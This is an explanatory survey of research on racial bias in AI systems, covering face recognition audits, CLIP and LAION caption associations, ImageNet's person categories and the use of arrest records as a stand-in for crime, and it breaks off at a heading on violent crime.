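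They suspect variation within the group is the cause. In another dataset with detailed labels, 58% of the African faces had skin type 5 on the Fitzpatrick scale and 39% had type 6, the darkest. A model that fits the more common tone will lighten the darkest faces. When they trained only on type 6 faces, the reconstructions came closer to the original colours. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that has seen only the darkest skin has little else to reproduce.

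Part of the measured bias also came from the classifier that judged the results. Blurring the original photos alone made it misjudge the skin type of more than 30% of African faces, compared with at most 6% for the other groups. But human annotators also found it much harder to identify the original skin type of African faces after compression, so compression did lighten these faces.

In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized*, a 2025 conference paper, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues studied five tables of personal data and two collections of medical images instead of faces. They removed part or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, then tested the models on data they had left intact. The table shows some of the gaps in false negative rates between the disadvantaged group and everyone else, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

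| Dataset and grouping | Whole group kept | 80% of group removed | All of group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Folktables census data, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adult census data, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The gap clearly increased only in the Adult data and the chest X-rays when the whole group was removed. Wrong labels did far more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult data to "low income", the gap rose to 0.21, the same as when they removed every woman. The longer version of the study, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), therefore recommends that developers with few well-labelled examples of a group use them for testing rather than training.

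This finding may not generalize, because removing 80% of a large group can still leave plenty of examples. The Adult training data contain more than 10,000 women, so a fifth of them is still over 2,000. The result also agrees with the estimate by Rolf and colleagues that the number of women in the training data hardly affects this prediction. Neither result is strong evidence about face recognition, where a group's own examples made a difference of up to 27 percentage points for African faces.

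### What could explain the different results

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to predict when the mix of groups in the training data will matter. Before a neural network produces a score, it converts the input into a list of intermediate numbers, called a representation. If X-rays of old and young patients with the same disease have similar representations, a rule learned from one group also works for the other, and the mix makes no difference. If the representations differ, the network needs examples from both groups.

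The first experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a network had to sort into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the network's accuracy on each colour stayed about the same whatever the mix of colours. But the network does have to recognise the digit. When the later stage of training included few digits below 5, accuracy on those digits dropped sharply, and the same happened with the higher digits when they were scarce.

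Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. The limit depends on ε, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations for examples with the same label. This is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region. If two models use the same representations but their final steps learned from different mixes of data, a group's accuracy can differ between the models by at most 2ε plus the difference in the models' overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the mix can change either group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

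On real data, how differently a model represented the groups predicted fairly well how much the mix of groups in the training data mattered. The chest X-ray model was just as accurate on old patients when this stage of training included none of them, but a skin-lesion model lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy on images from a source it had not trained on. In two larger radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type or angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. A group's rarity in the original data, or the model's poor initial performance on it, did not reliably predict that more examples would help.

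This explanation fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues. It may also fit face recognition, since the details that distinguish two African faces could differ from those that distinguish two European ones, but Alloula and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments covered only yes-or-no predictions and broad groups, and many of the effects were small. They also warn that people could misuse the result to justify collecting less data on marginalised groups.

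### Cameras and variation within a group

If the way a picture was taken can matter more than whom it shows, cameras are an obvious possible source of error. In *Interrogating AI Bias through Digital Art*, Gaskins (2022) recounts how Kodak created the "Shirley card", a reference picture of a white studio model, in the mid-1950s. Photo labs around the world used it to calibrate their colours, so film often underexposed darker skin and rendered it poorly. According to Gaskins, the bias carried over into digital images, and digital video in low light still fails to adjust for several skin tones at once.

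Underexposure removes information that a face recognition model needs. An ordinary digital photo records brightness in 256 steps. If a well-lit face covers steps 80 to 200, the camera has 120 steps to record the shape of a nose or a cheek. If an underexposed face covers steps 10 to 40, the camera has only 30. A training set with equal numbers of dark and light faces can therefore still hold less information about the dark ones.

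Equal numbers can also conceal differences between people in the same category. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that photos within one ethnic category contribute unequally to accuracy on that category, and proposes balancing datasets with continuous scores instead of a few labels. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) corrected labeling mistakes for several people whom the test set used by Gwilliam and colleagues had listed under more than one ethnicity. That paper also trains on BUPT-Balancedface and still adds a separate method for reducing bias.

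These experiments make the former Google employees' explanation plausible. Photo tagging depends on fine visual detail, and a model trained on few pictures of dark-skinned people, particularly in poor light, could easily fail on them. But the experiments also suggest that equal numbers of photos of each group might not have prevented the mistake.

### How a skewed test hides the errors

Developers normally keep some examples out of the training data and use them to test the finished model. If a group is as scarce in the test set as in the training set, the overall error rate hides the model's errors on that group. Suppose the group makes up 5% of the test set, and the model is wrong on 30% of that group but only 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, so the developer can truthfully report an accuracy of 96.6%.

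Such a score also gives the developer little reason to fix the problem. Reducing the majority's error by one percentage point improves the overall score as much as reducing the minority's error by 19 points, so a team that compares versions by overall accuracy will tend to work on the majority.

Reporting each group's error separately solves this only if the test includes enough people from each group. In a test of 1,000 photos, a group that makes up 5% of the total has only 50. If the model gets 15 of those wrong, the measured error is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 43%. With 1,000 photos of that group and the same error rate, the interval would be about 27% to 33%. Informal trials, such as Google's before launch, have the same weakness.

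A poorly chosen measure can hide a gap even in a large and varied test. Qiu and colleagues applied two standard measures of image distortion to the compressed faces and got nearly identical results for all racial groups. The lightening of African faces became clear only when they measured skin type.

### Audits of face software

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known audit to break results down by group. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo, using a set of faces more balanced by gender and skin type than earlier sets. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In a 2019 paper, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit and found that the three companies had reduced their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.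 According to Rolf and colleagues, companies had responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs did badly on, which often also raised overall accuracy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well algorithms recognise people, a different task from guessing gender, and does so on a much larger scale. For its report on demographic differences, NIST (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The main finding, as Gaskins summarises it, was that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

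NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives the most recent results. In this test, the software searches for a person in a database of about 350,000 people. A false positive occurs when it matches someone who isn't in the database to someone who is. NIST compares men and women from East Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it has no better record.

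The gap in error rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. NIST's highlighted examples include false positive rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. These figures partly reflect group sizes in the database, because a larger number of similar-looking people creates more chances for a false match. The database has about 94,000 East Asian women and only 11,000 West African women. After a rough correction for group size, one algorithm confused West African women about 4 times as often as East European women, and another about 60 times as often.

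Age adds to the differences. When one algorithm compared pairs of different people from the same group, it wrongly matched about 1 pair in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Even a low error rate matters in a large search. In an example from NIST, software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons. If it searched a database of 20,000 women for a woman who was not in it, it would return a false match about 18% of the time.

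NIST finds that the leading algorithms are very accurate but make more errors on some groups than others. The groups differ much more in false positives than in false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person. Asian and African people, women, old people and the very young usually get more false positives, though there are exceptions. Some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019.

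Police searches often use worse photos than these tests do. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police arrested him without corroborating evidence, so the false match was only part of the cause.

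### Why an audit does not reveal the cause

NIST attributes the differences in false positives between groups to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse data or train them to equalise the rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results for software that compares two photos, adds that false negatives depend strongly on picture quality. They are more common when dark skin is underexposed, when fair skin is overexposed, or when nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall or short person.

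These explanations are informed, but the audit can't confirm the part about training data because it measures only what the finished software does. FAS notes that commercial developers generally don't publish details of their training sets. The same gap could come from too few examples, poor photos, or a single threshold that suits one group's scores better than another's.

Suppose two companies' products both produce four times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. The first company trained its model on hardly any photos of Black women, while the second used plenty, but most were underexposed. The audit would give both products the same result, although the first company needs more photos and the second needs better ones. As with Google Photos, retraining each model with one change at a time would distinguish the two causes. Repeating the audit after a company has collected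 more data is weaker evidence, because the company may also have redesigned its model.

A more detailed test set can at least narrow down the possible causes. In November 2025, Sony AI released FHIBE, a collection of more than 10,000 photos of nearly 2,000 people who had agreed to this use. It records details such as lighting, camera settings and hairstyle, along with information the people gave about themselves. Sony found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced part of the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. An auditor with only gender labels would have found the gap but not its connection with hair, and even FHIBE can't show how many of those hairstyles were in the models' training data.

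## What image captions and categories teach a model about race

A large and varied set of photos can still misrepresent a group, because a model also learns from the words attached to the photos. In 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old student in Virginia, posted a video of two Google image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned groups of smiling young people, according to a USA Today story carried by KREM.

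Yonatan Zunger, who had handled Google's response to the "gorilla" tag, used these searches as an example in his 2017 essay. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?*, he argued that the results reflected how people used the two phrases. Media with high-quality pictures used "three black teenagers" almost only in crime stories, while "three white teenagers" came almost entirely from sellers of stock photos. On this account, the web held plenty of pictures of smiling Black teenagers, but presumably few had "three black teenagers" in the caption. The explanation is plausible but hard to check now because, as Zunger noted, both searches soon returned mostly news stories about the controversy.

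### How captions attach words to a group

Some models learn directly from captions, whereas a search engine only looks them up. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web and released in 2021. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) explains that one network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the same batch. The caption therefore serves as the label, although people write captions for other purposes, such as selling a photo or reporting an arrest.

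To classify a new photo, a user writes the possible labels as captions, such as "a photo of a criminal". If c_j is the photo's similarity to label j, that label's share of the total is

share of label j = exp(100 × c_j) / Σ exp(100 × c_k)

The shares always add up to 1, so some label gets the largest share even if all of them are wrong. Small differences in similarity produce large differences in share. If two labels have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, the first gets 73%, and if the second similarity drops to 0.22, the first gets 95%.

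Suppose crime words appear in the captions of 3% of one group's pictures and 1% of another's. A crime caption is then three times as likely to belong to a given picture of the first group as to one of the second, so training rewards the model for using group membership as a clue. If nothing else distinguished the pictures, an ideal model would rate the first group's pictures as more similar to crime captions by ln(3)/100, or about 0.011. That difference is enough to triple the odds that the model chooses "criminal" over a label that is equally common in both groups. As with biased arrest records, more data from the same sources would not close this gap.

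### ImageNet's categories for people

Before web captions became a common source of labels, researchers usually chose a list of categories and paid people to sort pictures into them. ImageNet, first presented in 2009, has more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories. Its creators took the categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, report that online workers sorted an average of 50 pictures a minute.

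ImageNet had 2,833 categories for people. Many were harmless, such as "Boy Scout" and "hairdresser", but the list also included "Convict", "Bad Person", "Drug Addict" and many racist slurs. One picture of a child in sunglasses carried the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

Besides the offensive words, Crawford and Paglen criticize ImageNet for treating all nouns alike, even though nouns range from descriptive to judgmental. A photo can show whether something is an apple but not whether someone is a failure, so a worker who has to find photos for the "failure" category can only go by appearances. A model trained on those photos learns which appearances led workers to guess "failure." More pictures or more careful workers wouldn't help, because there is no correct answer for the model to learn.

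To demonstrate the problem, Crawford and Paglen trained a model on only ImageNet's person categories and let people upload their own photos. Their tool, ImageNet Roulette, often returned insulting labels, as they intended. By then ImageNet's maintainers had taken the person categories offline, with a notice that they were "down for maintenance". ImageNet Roulette showed what such labels can teach a model, but most image classifiers had probably never learned them, because ImageNet's annual competition used a subset that left them out.

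With CLIP, the list of categories comes from the user, who can type "criminal" without collecting a single labelled photo.

### Offering a model the labels "criminal" and "animal"

OpenAI tested this itself in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) by having the model classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, the racially balanced set of faces. The possible labels included one for each combination of seven racial categories and two genders, plus three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table shows the percentage of faces in each racial category that received a crime or non-human label.

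| FairFace category | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Six years after the Google Photos mislabelling, a leading company's model still gave non-human labels to Black faces far more often than to any others. But it gave crime labels most often to White faces, contrary to what the teenagers example would suggest. This may be because the model assigns "criminal" only when that label matches a face better than all the race and gender labels do. If web captions seldom mention that a person is White, the label for White men may match even White men poorly, and the model will assign them "criminal" more often. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

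Later authors have sometimes merged the two columns. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a web dataset, gives 14% as the chance that CLIP assigned a Black person any of the seven added labels. That figure covers only the non-human labels, and the total for all seven is 30.8%. The total for White faces is almost the same, at 30.4%, so adding the columns hides the difference between the two groups.

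The choice of labels also affected the results by age. The model gave a crime or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child" to the list, this fell to 14.7% with the same model and photos. A developer can therefore reduce such errors by adding a label that fits, without retraining the model. But the model still associates faces with the word "criminal", so the errors can return when another user writes a different list.

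In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) ran a similar test on three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. They concluded that these versions linked groups with crime more unevenly than English-only versions did. However, they report the relative difference between groups instead of rates for each race, and their text and tables give different values for the same models, so the study is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

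### Whether more web data helps

If the errors came from a shortage of examples, a larger dataset should reduce them. Two audits tested this with LAION, a family of public datasets built from web pictures and their captions. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared models of the same design trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million picture-caption pairs, and LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion. The test photos came from the Chicago Face Database and showed 597 people who had stated their own race. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so neither could explain a difference between groups. Each model classified each photo as "human being" or as one of OpenAI's seven crime and non-human labels.

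Training on the larger dataset made the largest of these models label many more Black people "criminal". The share rose from 14.0% to 77.4% for Black men and from 21.2% to 41.3% for Black women. The model's accuracy on a standard object recognition test still rose by 1.5 percentage points.

Smaller models often changed in the opposite direction. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test on 14 models. The table shows the percentage of each group that one smaller model labelled "criminal". That model had about a third as many adjustable numbers as the largest.

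| Group | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89.0 | 49.5 |
| Latino men | 84.1 | 38.5 |
| White men | 62.6 | 26.9 |
| Asian men | 41.8 | 9.6 |
| Black women | 43.8 | 32.7 |
| Latina women | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| White women | 12.8 | 21.1 |
| Asian women | 7.5 | 1.8 |

The percentages are high for everyone partly because of the choice of labels. The only inoffensive label on the list was "a human being", which few people would use to caption a portrait. The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the model chose from the same labels for every group. This model labelled Black men "criminal" more often than White men with both the smaller and the larger dataset.

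The models in these comparisons differed in more than the size of their datasets. Judging by the large models' names, the one with more data processed about 32 billion examples during training, counting repeats, against about 13 billion for the other. The larger dataset was also filtered less strictly. LAION's creators had used CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and caption had a similarity below 0.3, and they lowered this limit to 0.28 for the larger set. Birhane and colleagues ran the captions through a program that detects hateful, aggressive or targeted speech, which flagged 0.298% of them in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. That increase seems too small to explain a jump from 14% to 77%.

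*Multimodal datasets* warns that filtering with CLIP can also pass CLIP's associations on to the new dataset. For example, if CLIP matched the word "judge" less closely with Black women than with White men, an accurate caption of a Black judge might score 0.29 and be dropped, while the same caption on a picture of a White judge scored 0.31 and stayed. Models would then be trained on even fewer pictures of Black judges than the web contains.

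Non-human labels became rarer. In the 2024 audit, the models' scores for them were close to zero with both datasets. The Chicago photos are clear studio portraits, which might make people easier to recognise, but *DataComp* (2023) found the same with everyday pictures. In a repeat of OpenAI's test on FairFace and another collection, its models, trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group. They were still unequal in other ways, and mistook about a fifth of Black men in FairFace for women.

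### Counting what the captions contain

All these tests examine finished models. Finding out whether the associations come from the data requires counting who appears in the pictures and which words go with them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this for nearly the whole dataset in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software drew more than 276 million boxes around people. After discarding the smallest boxes, they used classifiers to estimate the perceived gender and race of the remaining 200 million people. The race classifier agreed with human raters only moderately well, about as well as two raters agreed with each other. It marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

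They then found every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Crime words accompanied pictures of Black people nearly twice as often as pictures of White people (1.51 ÷ 0.78), and pictures of Middle Eastern people nearly four times as often. The pattern is the one Zunger described, but measured over millions of captions instead of two searches. The count does not show what the people in the pictures had done. A caption with the word "murder" may accompany a photo of the victim, a detective or a lawyer, but CLIP's training associates the face with the word in every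 case.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether such counts predict the gender bias a model learns. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among the pictures whose captions contained it, using only pictures that showed just men or just women. They compared this share with how much more closely CLIP matched the word to photos of women than to photos of men. In a straight-line fit, the share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photos. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it accounted for 63% and 64%. The remaining variation could come from indirect links between words, or from training itself.

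The often-quoted figure of 60–70% applies only to gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with non-white people. White people filled about 28% of the boxes and Black people about 7%. A word that occurs with 100 people would occur with about seven Black people on average, and chance could easily make that two or twelve. Because non-white people are under-represented, it is harder to measure how the captions portray them.

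Captions probably also cause racial associations, since CLIP learns about race and gender by the same process and the crime captions are skewed by race. But nobody has measured how much of the racial bias captions explain, and existing results only partly match this explanation. Black men received the most "criminal" labels in the smaller LAION model, as expected from the captions. Yet the largest model trained on LAION-400M gave that label to more Black women than Black men, although crime words accompany men more often. Girrbach and colleagues write that their counts confirm OpenAI's earlier findings, but in OpenAI's test, CLIP gave crime labels most often to White faces, which are underrepresented in LAION's crime captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own unpublished collection, whose captions may differ. The most direct test would be to retrain a model after balancing the crime captions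 across races, which Girrbach and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Filtering for quality

Comparing many models is another, less direct way to separate the effect of the data from that of the design. Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Their race tests measured whether a model associated European American faces or names more with pleasant words and pictures, and African American ones more with unpleasant words and pictures. They expressed each gap as an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average associations divided by the standard deviation. The choice of training dataset predicted these gaps better than anything else they examined, and the model's architecture hardly mattered.

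Developers often clean web data by having a neural network keep the image-caption pairs that make a model more accurate. Models trained on data filtered this way had bias effect sizes about 0.6 higher than the baseline. One explanation is that the filter favors typical pairs, which include stereotypical ones.

The analysis behind this result pooled the race, gender and age tests with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. A better model may well learn these harmless associations more strongly. The link between accuracy and measured bias was particularly strong in these tests, while in some of the gender tests more accurate models showed less bias. The study is therefore good evidence that the dataset matters, but weaker evidence that filtering for accuracy increases racial bias in particular. *Scaling Vision-Language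 Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers a similar range of datasets, with models of up to 3.6 billion adjustable numbers, and concludes that making models larger is not enough to reduce bias.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

Many newer systems answer questions about pictures or edit them, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, so a list of labels no longer shows everything they have learned. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to alter computer-generated faces to look like those of people with or without a criminal record. The models carried out more than 97% of these requests, but almost always refused to judge from a photo whether someone was gay.

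The researchers then trained a separate classifier to tell the "criminal" faces from the "innocent" ones. It was right about 71–77% of the time for Google's model and 86–87% for OpenAI's, compared with 50% for guessing. The instructions ruled out mugshots in one version of the test, so the models must have used other signs. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had requested one. Datta and colleagues do not report whether the models made the "criminal" faces darker, which is the more important question for race.

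Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked open models to name the racial category of FairFace photos. One model assigned every Latino and Southeast Asian face in tightly cropped photos to another group. Two others used the same image network and the same training procedure for combining pictures with text, but different language models. One called 63% of the Latino faces East Asian, while the other mostly called them Indian or White. What a system learns about race can therefore depend on its language model as well as on the pictures and captions it is trained on.

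## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Criminal records, like image captions, reflect more than what a model is meant to learn. An arrest depends on what the suspect did, but also on whether a victim called the police, where officers were patrolling and which offences their department had told them to look for.

Developers use arrests as a proxy label for crime because the alternatives are impractical. To learn whether a released defendant committed another offence, a researcher would have to follow the defendant or trust what the defendant reported. Arrest records include a name, a date and an offence, and courts already hold them for thousands of people.

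*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the path from a crime to a criminal record as a funnel. A victim or witness reports the crime, or an officer discovers it. The officer then makes an arrest, issues a fine or lets the person go with a warning. The authorities decide whether to bring charges, and a court decides whether to convict. Some tools use convictions instead of arrests, which removes some innocent people from the data but adds the decisions of prosecutors and courts to those of the police.

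### Offending times the chance of arrest

If police arrested only people who had committed an offence, a group's recorded rate would be the product of two numbers:

recorded rate = offending rate × an offender's chance of arrest

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit an offence over two years, and police arrest 50% of the offenders in the first group and 70% in the second. The recorded rates are then 15% and 21%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the second group 40% riskier, although both groups offend equally often. More data of the same kind won't correct this, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods.

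The records would also show 15% and 21% if 25% of the first group and 35% of the second had offended and police had arrested 60% of the offenders in each. Arrest data alone can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a fairness check that uses the same records, as Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues point out in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). Attributing the whole gap to policing is as large an assumption as attributing none of it to policing.

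Many tools predict whether police will arrest a person at least once, and each further offence gives police another chance to do so. When two groups face different chances of arrest per offence, repeat offending therefore reduces the ratio between their risks of at least one arrest. If the chance per offence is 5% in one group and 7% in the other, the second group's risk is 1.4 times as high for people who offend once. For people who offend 20 times, the risks are 64% and 77%, so the ratio falls to 1.2.

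For the same number of offences, however, the number of arrests differs between groups by the full ratio of their chances of arrest, and many tools use earlier arrests as an input. If police catch half of one group's offences and 70% of the other's, seven arrests correspond on average to 14 offences in the first group but only 10 in the second. The chance of arrest therefore affects both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts.

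Decisions about charges and convictions further change the gap between the groups. If 60% of arrests in the first group and 70% in the second lead to a conviction, the original arrest rates of 15% and 21% become conviction rates of 9% and 14.7%. The second group's rate is then 63% higher than the first's, up from 40% higher for arrests. If the two conviction percentages were swapped, the gap would shrink.

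### Patrols and drug enforcement

Separating the two factors requires a measure of behaviour that doesn't come from the police. Health surveys provide one for drugs, because many people will admit to drug use in a confidential interview. Kristian Lum and William Isaac used survey data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, and compared the result with police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. Estimated drug use was spread evenly across the city. But police made 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard, two poor and mostly non-white areas, than in other neighbourhoods, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

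Some critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that most drug use takes place indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Travel between neighbourhoods probably can't explain a difference as large as 200 to 1. The estimate of drug use is less reliable than the arrest count, though, because the researchers applied survey data to a simulated population rather than counting drug users in West Oakland.

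Another objection was that software for planning patrols uses crime reports instead of arrests. HRDAG answers that the Oakland data already included reports that led to no arrest, and that reports also depend on police attention and on residents' willingness to call. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum and Isaac ran such software on the records and found that it would have sent officers where they would target Black people at about twice the rate of White people.

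Police may have reasons other than race for patrolling some areas more. Gaston and colleagues (2023) write that crime and decaying social conditions help determine where police concentrate, which often widens racial disparities. They also write that researchers struggle to separate the effect of a suspect's race from the effect of the place. A risk tool trained on arrest records learns from the higher chance of arrest in heavily patrolled areas, whatever the reason for the patrols.

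*Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison for much of the country. It divided the number of incidents of marijuana use, possession and buying that police recorded from 2017 to 2019 by the estimated number of days on which people used the drug. In about 70% of the 2,083 counties with data, this enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for White people.

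Differences in how people buy marijuana explain part of the gap. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, 35% of Black buyers and 20% of White buyers bought it in public, and Black buyers also bought it more often. When Butcher and colleagues replaced days of use with days of buying in public, the share of counties with a ratio above two fell to 28%. They conclude that enforcement focuses on visible behaviour, which disproportionately affects Black people.

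Most of the disparity seems to arise before an officer decides whether to make an arrest. In metropolitan areas, 21% of marijuana incidents involving young Black men ended without an arrest, compared with 23% for young White men. But an officer usually has to search someone to find marijuana, and the police data don't record what led to the search.

The pattern extends beyond marijuana. The enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people in 73% of counties for drink-driving and in 62% for public drunkenness. These figures have weaknesses. People under-report their drug use, and Black respondents may do so more, though Butcher and colleagues think the difference is too small to explain the gap. The police data also count most Hispanic people as White, which could make the gap look smaller than it is.

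Enforcement also changes over time. The racial disparity in marijuana enforcement grew during the 2010s, and it grew fastest in states that legalised the drug, even as total incidents there fell. For drug arrests overall, a 2020 study summarised by The Society Pages found that the gap between Black and White people was narrowing. A tool trained on arrests from ten years ago may therefore reflect enforcement patterns that no longer exist.

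### Speeding measured from phones

Phones can record speeding directly, whereas drug surveys depend on honest answers. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, used phone locations recorded every ten seconds to calculate how fast 222,838 drivers for the ride service Lyft in Florida were driving before any officer got involved. They matched the drivers to state records of speeding tickets. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24–33% more likely to get a ticket than White drivers, and they paid 23–34% more in fines.

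This study isolates the second factor in the formula, the chance that police record an offence, better than the drug studies do. Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) describes its limits. Lyft drivers have good reason to obey the speed limit, so the analysis includes only about 1,400 tickets. A model also had to estimate each driver's race, partly from a profile photo. If its mistakes were random, they would mix the groups together and make the measured gap too small.

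The researchers found similar accident and reoffending rates among White and minority drivers and concluded that some officers prefer to ticket minorities. That claim about motive is less certain than the gap in ticketing. A speeding ticket isn't an arrest, but a traffic stop can lead to a search and then to a drug arrest.

### Two benchmarks for Seattle's drug market

Studies of drug dealing in Seattle reached opposite conclusions because they compared arrests with different things. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) found that 64% of the people Seattle police arrested for delivering drugs between 1999 and 2001 were Black. *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2008) updated this work for two organisations involved in a lawsuit over selective enforcement. In four months of records from 2005 and 2006, 67% of the people arrested for delivering drugs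 other than marijuana were Black, compared with 8% of the city's population.

To find out who was actually dealing, observers watched outdoor drug sales, and interviewers asked needle exchange clients who had last supplied them. The table compares the results for downtown Seattle.

| Source | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 204 drug deliveries that observers saw | 33% | 50% |
| 307 purchases that needle-exchange clients described | 12% | 52% |
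| 75 people arrested for delivery | 85% | 9% |

Black people's share of arrestees was 2.6 times their share of the deliveries that observers saw, while White people's share of arrestees was less than a fifth of their share of deliveries. Beckett calculates that police were 13.6 times as likely to arrest a Black person who delivered drugs downtown as a White person who did. The exact ratio is uncertain because only seven of the arrestees were White, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

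Beckett attributes most of the racial disparity in drug delivery arrests to the police department's focus on crack cocaine. Crack accounted for 73% of delivery arrests across the city, and 73% of the people arrested for delivering it were Black, compared with less than 20% for other drugs. Public health, weapons and residents' complaints did not explain why police concentrated on crack.

Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012), in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*, compared Seattle's drug arrests with residents' calls to the police about drugs. Measured against those calls, Black and Hispanic people were not over-represented among those arrested. According to *Michael Smith*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of one of the researchers, police arrested Black and White people at nearly identical rates downtown, and across the city Black people were about 1.5 times less likely to be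 arrested than White people.

Calls are a reasonable benchmark for judging whether the police discriminated, since responding to complaints is part of their job. They are a worse measure of who sells drugs, because they depend on what residents notice, whom they suspect and whether they call. Beckett also found that most complaints led to no arrest and that most arrests involved no complaint. The direct observations are better evidence of whether arrests measure drug dealing because they come closer to measuring behaviour, though they covered only outdoor sales in two areas and took place in 2007, after the arrests.

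### Violent crime

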